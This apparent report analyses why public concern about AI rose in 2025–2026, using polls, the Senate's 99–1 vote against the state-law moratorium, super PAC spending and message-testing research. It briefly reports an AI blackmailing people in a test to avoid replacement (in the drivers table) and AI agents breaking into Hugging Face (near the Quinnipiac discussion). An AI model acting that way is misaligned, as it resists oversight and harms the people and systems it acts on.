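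British figures also suggest that using AI does not reliably build trust in it. In December 2025, YouGov found that 34% of adults in the United Kingdom used AI frequently and another 25% used it occasionally. 20% said their trust in AI had increased over the past year, 24% said it had decreased, and half reported no change. The trust figures include people who never use AI, and people may not accurately remember how much they trusted it before. Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI would be a better test.

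In the same research, 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and 59% used AI at least occasionally. At least 34% must therefore both use AI and have this concern (75 + 59 − 100 = 34).

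## How politics joined the separate worries

Until 2025, parents who feared chatbots, singers who feared voice cloning and researchers who feared extinction had little reason to lobby Congress together. Then Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and all three groups stood to lose from it.

### The ten-year ban

Congress had passed few laws on AI, so most of the rules came from the states. By mid-2025, nearly 100 state laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation, a very broad form of federal preemption, into Trump's tax and spending bill. It covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", which could include software that sorts job applications. The House passed the bill 215 to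 214 on 22 May, as Sullivan (2025) reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill but said she would have voted no if she had known about the ban, according to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The margin was so narrow that her no vote alone would have defeated the bill.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal grants for internet access, so a state that regulated AI could lose money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to this risk and to losing AI laws that their states valued. According to Inside Privacy, the opponents soon included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, wrote for the governors that they supported his AI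 plans but not a measure that took away their power to protect citizens.

On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, that shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on copying a performer's voice or likeness. But a law could lose its exemption if it placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems. If a state forbade chatbots to flirt with children, for example, a company could have argued in court that the law was intended to burden chatbots and so wasn't exempt. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that the research group LawAI warned that night that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and that advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office too.

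Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing to delete the ban. Early on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted to keep it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, since even Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear he would lose. The White House and Republican leaders in both chambers had initially supported the ban, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

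### A coalition of people with something to lose

Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, counted more than 140 organisations in the coalition it led against the ban. Opponents included the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to CalMatters (2025). The day before the vote, the Future of Life Institute signed a letter to Senate leaders alongside Greenpeace, the Music Artists Coalition and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had represented Megan Garcia.

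Many of them could point to a particular law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, told Woolf that Texas had just passed protections for children and that its legislature would not meet again for two years. Musicians had Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI copies of their voices. Cantwell mentioned state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Laws on autonomous vehicles matter to the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers. Attorneys general would have lost laws they enforce. People worried about extinction hoped that states would regulate the most capable models, as California's legislators had tried to do in 2024.

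Some religious conservatives had a more basic objection. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room*, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". State laws would not resolve this objection, but someone who holds it has little reason to support freeing AI companies from regulation for a decade.

Transformer argues that the vote was a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for people worried about catastrophic risk. Blackburn had accepted the ban while she believed it would not harm children and performers. Transformer also argues that a ban covering only laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. Nobody can test this, but Blackburn's change of mind fits it well. Greene is a partial counterexample. She objected that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years, which is closer to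 a fear of catastrophe than to a complaint about existing harm.

### Different harms, the same culprit

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who later co-sponsored the bill against AI companions for minors, was among the first senators to demand an end to the proposal, an ally told Woolf. Blackburn said states had protected children and copyright while Congress had not. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich "Big Tech billionaires" (Nextgov, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). Bernie Sanders, on the left of the Senate, also opposed the ban.

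Bannon, who signed the statement on superintelligence that October, complained about "tech bros" going without regulation for a decade. Davis called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He and Markey were describing the same companies, though they agree on little else. According to AP, many conservatives already distrusted those companies because they believed social media platforms had censored them during the pandemic and around elections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, thought this hostility decided the outcome.

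Because they had a common opponent, people didn't have to agree on which harm was worst. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction could still oppose the ban because a teenager had died, and someone who blames parents for what their children do online could oppose it because she was worried about her job.

By the November 2026 elections, some politicians were combining the separate worries about AI. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, described tech titans who build bunkers while warning that AI might cause human extinction. This turned a catastrophic risk into a complaint about the rich. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, said AI might cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". Both remarks appear in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

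### The second attempt and Trump's order

In autumn 2025, House Republicans reportedly considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill. On 18 November Trump called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). A week later 36 attorneys general, writing through the National Association of Attorneys General, urged Congress to reject the ban. They warned about scams and chatbots' harmful conversations with users. More than 270 state lawmakers also objected.

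Congress didn't enact a ban, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so he used less direct means:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money.
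- Two of Trump's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override state laws.

Trump told the advisers that the proposed bill should not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own use of AI. He may have exempted child safety and data centers because they were among the subjects on which he was most likely to face another broad coalition. But the exemptions applied only to the bill, so the task force could still challenge those laws in court.

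### The case for one national rule

Trump argued in the order that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate what happens beyond their borders. The second argument is a good one, because a company that trains one model for the whole country may have to build it to suit the strictest large state. Californian legislators can then end up setting rules for people in Ohio who never voted for them.

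State laws can also conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that some laws require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that could be used to check them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A large company can pay lawyers to work this out, but a small one might leave the state.

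The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, and 131 became law. It estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so nearly all of the supposed saving depends on the group's own assumptions about how much AI will help the economy.

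Supporters of the ban in 2025 also said state rules would help China. Opponents replied that they wanted to beat China too, and that other industries follow different rules in different states. The ban's biggest weakness was that its sponsors offered no national standard to replace the state laws. The arguments about conflicting rules support a federal law on AI much better than ten years without one. Paxton herself wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

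### Money in the midterms

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI, companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, according to Woolf. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The donors included Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of the super PACs, Leading the Future, became the main election group supporting light national regulation.

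Public First launched months later to oppose it, and AI industry money then funded both sides of the debate over regulating the industry. Amodei gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections, as Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
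| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, by the first reports | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

NDTV Profit reported these figures. The success rates say little about influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats.

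Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on advanced AI, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. His supporters at Public First had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future, so it is hard to conclude that he lost because of money. But the attack on him hurt his opponents too, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. Sledge found that the AI groups then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

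White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. This is weak evidence of a revolt against AI. Much of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main group alone spent $166 million. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whatever they thought about AI. Donors didn't always benefit when their candidate won, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

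### Whether politicians followed the public or led it

The Senate fight over preemption can't have caused the early rise in concern, because YouGov had recorded its 13-point increase in negative views by the end of June 2025, before the 99–1 vote made headlines. The rise in concern didn't necessarily sway senators either. The House had passed the ban in May, when concern was already rising, and the pressure that changed the Senate came from governors, activists and organised groups. Demand Progress said its campaigns led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about AI policy, which is fewer than one American adult in 2,500.

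Politicians may have contributed to later increases in public concern. Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof" of what to think. Republican voters evidently didn't just copy Trump's enthusiasm for AI, since a majority of them told the AP-NORC Center in September 2026 that it was developing too fast. They could have been listening to Bannon or Hawley instead, so the poll doesn't rule out influence from politicians.

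The clearest evidence that AI mattered to voters is NBC's November 2026 exit poll. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The 56% suggests that the issue influenced votes, which the general polls on AI didn't show. But the question combined AI with data centers, and a voter can call several issues major factors, so the result doesn't show that AI mattered more than the cost of living.

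By then, candidates were both responding to public concern and spreading it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes how Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used voters' unease about data centers to defeat Republican incumbents. Candidates choose a subject because voters already dislike it, then buy advertisements that reach voters who had not thought much about it.

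### What became of preemption in 2026

Trump's administration kept trying to override state laws without Congress. In March the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

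Legal pressure may have led Colorado to change its law anyway. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI both sued over it, and in May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Butler's group complained that the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements. But in Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though Schruers's association had asked him to veto it.

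Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a bill in Congress to override some state laws for three years. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and bar states from giving them new duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could keep their protections for minors. The bill would therefore limit the kind of state law that people worried about catastrophic risk most wanted, but spare those that had mattered most to Blackburn. Transformer had predicted a similar split in the coalition. Fiefia also objected to the time limit because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

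After the election, Trahan proposed making the bill a floor, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal law required companies to report a serious incident within three days, a state could still require a report within one day, but a state law that allowed a week would be overridden. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the beginning of December. Trump could also veto whatever Congress passed.

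On 22 November the National Governors Association also asked Congress for a national framework in which the federal government would handle national and international risks and states would keep their power to protect consumers, workers and children. *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (PYMNTS) called this a bipartisan agreement. A federal minimum that states could exceed would suit the governors better than the companies, which would still face different rules in different states. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are stronger, and that won't always be obvious, since a state might require faster reports than the federal law but fewer audits.

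## Which worries drove the rise

Politicians could combine the fears of parents, workers and people worried about extinction without asking which of those fears had grown. The table lists the main drivers of concern, roughly by date, with the clearest change that followed each. Any of these changes may also have had other causes.

| Driver | Date | Central claim | Kind of risk | What moved afterwards |
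|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' pursuit of superintelligence | From 5 January 2025 | AI far beyond human ability is within reach | Catastrophic, though the companies mostly promised benefits | Attitude: negative views of AI in YouGov's polls, 34% to 40% by March |
| Data centers | All year | They raise bills and spoil neighborhoods | Everyday | Attitude: national opposition, 14% in March to 42% in December |
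| *AI 2027* | 3 April | Humans could lose control of AI within a few years | Catastrophic | Attitude: concern about extinction, 37% in March to 43% in June |
| Blackmail by Claude in a test | 22 May | An AI may threaten people to avoid replacement | Catastrophic | Attitude: the same rise in concern about extinction |
| Federal preemption | May to July, then November and December | Congress would stop states from protecting people | Mostly everyday | Political action: a 99–1 vote in the Senate |
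| Warnings about office jobs | 28 May | AI could take half of entry-level office jobs | Everyday | Attitude: Americans expecting fewer jobs, 73% to 79% in a year |
| Fake media and schoolwork | All year | AI weakens people's skills and makes the truth harder to find | Everyday | Attitude: strong worry about deepfakes and dependence, up five points each by June |
| Teenage suicides | Setzer suit in October 2024, Raine suit on 26 August 2025 | Chatbots can harm vulnerable children | Everyday | Attention: searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" |
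| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 16 September | Superintelligence would kill everyone | Catastrophic | Attention: bestseller lists and television interviews |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence | 22 October | Nobody should build it until it is safe | Catastrophic | Attention: more than 50,000 signatures |

After most of the everyday drivers, attitudes changed on the specific issue each one raised. After the book and the call for prohibition, the clearest change was in attention. No clear rise in salience can be attributed to any of the ten drivers.

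### Which drivers came early enough

The 13-point rise in negative expectations that YouGov measured had happened by the end of June 2025, before the Raine suit, the book and the call for prohibition.

YouGov also asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines those who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned.

| When | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expected negative effects on society |
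|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |

Between December and March, negative expectations rose by six points while concern about extinction hardly changed, so fear of extinction is a poor explanation for the first half of the rise. *AI 2027* can't explain it either, because it hadn't come out yet. The remaining candidates are Altman's announcement that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence, the $500 billion plan for data centers, Trump's reversal of Biden's policy and people's ordinary experience of AI.

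From March to June the two measures rose by similar amounts. The second half of the rise could therefore have come from fear of extinction, or from a growing dislike of AI that made people more willing to say they feared extinction. These three-month changes barely exceed the margin of error, so the difference between the two halves is only suggestive.

Another large survey casts some doubt on the early rise that YouGov found. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. It then estimated how likely a random person from this survey was to be more worried than a random person from its July to September 2024 survey. The result was 51%, where 50% would mean no change, compared with 57% to 59% when the baseline was 2023. YouGov's early rise could still be real,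 because YouGov asked whether people expected bad effects, which isn't the same as worrying about them.

The eight-point rise Gallup measured between May 2025 and May 2026 fits the timing of the later drivers better than that of the earlier ones. That period includes the Raine suit, the book, the call for prohibition, the job warnings and most of the growth in opposition to data centers. With one reading a year, nobody can tell which of them mattered most.

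### Did fear of extinction grow?

The six-point increase between March and June 2025 is the best evidence that worry about catastrophic risk contributed to the rise, but it did not take concern to a new high. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults. When YouGov polled 1,989 adults that November, the total was 43%. A year later it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

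The ten-point fall is much too large to be chance, though the April 2023 poll had only three questions and the later polls covered many aspects of AI, which may have affected the answers a little. So the rise in concern about extinction from the previous winter to June 2025 was mainly a return to its 2023 level.

Britain provides some evidence that warnings about extinction can change minds. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden jump in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had been asking for six years. The jump came in the year that ChatGPT spread and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. Their effects are hard to separate, but the public would not have reacted this way if it simply refused to think about extinction.

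People still rank AI well below other threats. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In August 2025, YouGov let people choose up to three causes they thought most likely. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). AI's 16% is much lower than the 43% who had expressed concern in June, because choosing a cause requires people to compare it with others.

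The question about concern is also ambiguous because it doesn't make clear whether people should take into account how likely extinction is, as a comment on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out. A woman who puts the chance at one in a thousand might answer "not very concerned" because it is so small, or "very concerned" because her children would die.

Concern appeared much higher by September 2026, when Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and warnings about rogue agents had been in the news. These events could plausibly have increased concern, since people no longer had to imagine an AI acting against its makers' wishes.

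But Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for comparison, and in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face attack, YouGov had already found 75% of British adults concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap between 43% and 73%, because saying AI "could potentially threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than saying it "will cause the end of the human race".

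The same Quinnipiac poll suggests that rogue AI wasn't the main fear even then. In the poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents harming it. Both can be catastrophic risks, but only the second is the danger in *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, about the same as in March, so any fear the summer's incidents caused didn't change what people expected from AI day to day.

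### What people gave as their reasons

Kennedy and colleagues let people who rated the risks of AI as high explain why in their own words, which avoided suggesting dangers they might not have thought of. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) breaks down the reasons more fully, based on 1,515 people surveyed in June 2025.

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share |
|---|---|
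| Loss of human abilities and connections | 27% |
| – including dependence on AI, laziness or thinking less | 22% |
| Less accurate information | 18% |
| – including difficulty telling what is real | 11% |
| Human control of AI | 17% |
| – AI taking over | 9% |
| – No control over AI | 8% |
| Use by criminals and others with bad intentions | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
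| Harm to the environment | 2% |
| Inequality | 2% |

Among the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high, 9% mentioned AI taking over and 9% mentioned job loss, so each answer represents about 5% of all adults. The result for jobs is surprising, because large majorities expect losses when pollsters ask about them. Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025) found in July that 67% of Americans thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Evidently people can expect job losses without seeing them as the main danger.

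The most common reason had the least organised campaign behind it. No bestseller had argued that AI makes people lazy, and the MIT essay study came out after Pew had started interviewing. The issues that got the most news coverage later in the year barely appear in Pew's results. There is no category for children's safety, and the 2% who mentioned the environment may not have been thinking of data centers.

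Pew asked about risks to "society as a whole", so someone worried about their own electricity bill may not have mentioned it. The answers also can't show which of these fears had grown.

### Messages that make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025, ending the day before the Future of Life Institute published its call for prohibition.

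Each person answered 15 questions. In each one they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. The technique, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas someone rating messages one at a time can call them all very important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total:

1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,543

The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract a message's "least" choices from its "most" choices and divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, a message with 1,100 "most compelling" choices and 750 "least compelling" choices in 3,500 appearances would score (1,100 − 750) ÷ 3,500 = 0.1. Every question produces one "most" and one "least" choice, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero.

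Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by messages about children. Scores for the messages about children varied least, so their exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk tended to lose, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

The scores are relative, so warnings about extinction may still move people. Someone who found all four messages alarming would still have to call one the least compelling, and her answers could be the same as those of someone who found all four ridiculous.

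People seem to respond more to familiar dangers than to extinction as such, but the results don't divide neatly into everyday harms and catastrophic risks. Inequality, an everyday harm, did poorly, while an AI-designed weapon that kills millions did better. Age also mattered. The abstract of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six.

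With only three messages per theme, one bad message could drag down a whole theme's average. In the mental health theme, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" pulled the average below zero, while the other two messages averaged zero. Better wording might also have improved the result for extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues aren't neutral, since they want the public to demand regulation and argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail.

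A more basic problem is that their measure records whether people say a message would make them act, not whether they do. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that did best in the test may therefore prompt few letters to Congress. The test also doesn't show what raised concern earlier in the year, since a message can motivate people who were already worried without worrying anyone new.

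Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why the threat of extinction does little to raise public concern about AI. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find it hard to care about something unconnected to their own lives. These effects are well known in other areas, but the researchers acknowledge that no direct experiments of theirs show the same effects for AI.

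One possible counterexample is the 1983 TV film *The Day After*, which affected American opinion on nuclear weapons by showing mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities, so nuclear war was not abstract to them. If this is right, real incidents with rogue AI could make warnings about extinction more persuasive than they were in October 2025.

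A small study of people who heard the argument at length also had more favourable results. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after an event about the book at Harvard in March 2026. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a conversation in which Kestin raised objections, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them.

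People who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual, as their starting estimate suggests. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. Still, the newcomers were not put off by the subject. An hour of argument may change minds that one sentence in a survey can't, but very few Americans will ever hear such a talk.

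### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, around the release of the one-sentence statement, and the Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose when three people's deaths made the news: a Belgian man in April 2023, Sewell Setzer in October 2024 and Adam Raine in August 2025.

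The last of these peaks, in late August 2025, was far larger than any connected with extinction. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then, rose at the same time. Even a small rise in searches for "AI extinction" that month seems to have been a by-product of interest in the suicides.

This is the best evidence that a particular driver made people look for a political response. But the super PAC pledges came on the same day as the Raine suit, and the report on Meta's chatbot rules had come out only twelve days before, so some of the searches may have had other causes.

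Google Trends scales each line relative to the highest point in the comparison and doesn't publish the number of searches, so "near zero" means small next to the peak and could still be many thousands of people. The choice of search terms also matters, because someone who had just heard Yudkowsky on television would be more likely to type his name or the title of his book than "AI extinction". The data end in September 2025, so they barely cover the book's publication and miss the call for prohibition.

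A search also shows that a person was interested, but not whether they were worried beforehand. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, two months before the Raine suit. By then, 69% of parents were worried about their children developing a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship with one. The Raine case drew a surge of attention to a fear many parents already had.

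### Whether the worries compete

Critics have complained since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If they are right, the book and *AI 2027* could have reduced concern about jobs or deepfakes. The two could also have increased that concern, since someone alarmed about one danger may start to take others more seriously.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York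 Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest stay the same.

Reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The only real evidence of a drop came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would have less impact if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale.

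Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Across the experiments, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, regardless of what they had read.

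Participants in the experiments read a few headlines and answered straight away, so the results don't show what months of news about extinction would do. All three experiments took place in the first half of 2024, before any of the 2025 drivers. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the study to argue that we should generally assume claims of distraction are false, which goes further than the evidence does.

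The experiments provide little evidence about institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift even if no individual cares less about present harms. A government office with ten inspectors can't test every model for help with bioweapons and also check every hiring program for bias, even though a voter can worry about both.

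Ordinary surveys also show that the same people tend to hold both worries. Rethink Priorities asked 2,818 of its respondents to rate their agreement with several statements about AI from −3 to +3. People who agreed with a statement about present concerns, such as biased algorithms and privacy, also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger. Agreement averaged 1.4 for the first statement and 1.2 for the second.

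Some respondents saw a version that put present harms ahead of speculative ones. Agreement fell to 1.0, but it still correlated positively with agreement with the statement about significant danger. Respondents who agreed that AI development should go faster tended to agree less about the risks, which suggests that the correlation was not simply due to people agreeing with every statement they were shown.

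These findings make it harder to attribute the rise to any single cause. If worries reinforce each other, a story about extinction could have raised concern about deepfakes, and a lawsuit over a teenager's death could have made people more willing to believe that AI might escape control. That would fit the near-identical increases YouGov found in five worries between March and June 2025. It would also mean that the reason people give for their concern may not be what first made them uneasy.

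### Distrust, party and income

Worry about AI in 2025 does not seem to have belonged mainly to one party. In August, the same share of Democrats, independents and Republicans, 36%, told YouGov that the drawbacks of AI outweighed the benefits. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel negative about AI in general, by 43% to 34%. A Rethink Priorities survey that spring, which asked different questions, had found Democrats somewhat more worried. Democrats might have turned against AI out of dislike for Trump, who embraced the industry in January 2025, but the two surveys don't show whether opinion changed faster in one party than in the other.

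Trippenbach and colleagues propose more broadly that many people see AI, like insecure jobs and rising prices, as part of a system that already works against them. In their five-country survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI. Of all respondents, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A focus group participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" only saw dollar signs.

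YouGov's August poll doesn't show the same pattern by income. In households earning at least $100,000, 40% of people thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, compared with 33% in households earning under $50,000. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and poorer respondents were twice as likely to say they didn't know. But Rethink Priorities' larger survey found more worry among people with lower incomes, so the explanation may still be partly right.

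In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But when Pew asked people to give reasons in their own words, only 2% mentioned distrust of technology companies in general. People may express the same feeling differently, for instance by saying that nobody controls AI.

A constant level of distrust can explain who worries about AI, but distrust would have had to grow to explain why more people worried in 2025 than in 2024. In Gallup's polls, it grew substantially only among young adults, who also became more negative about AI that year. Either change could have caused the other, since people who come to dislike a product may also stop trusting the companies that use it.
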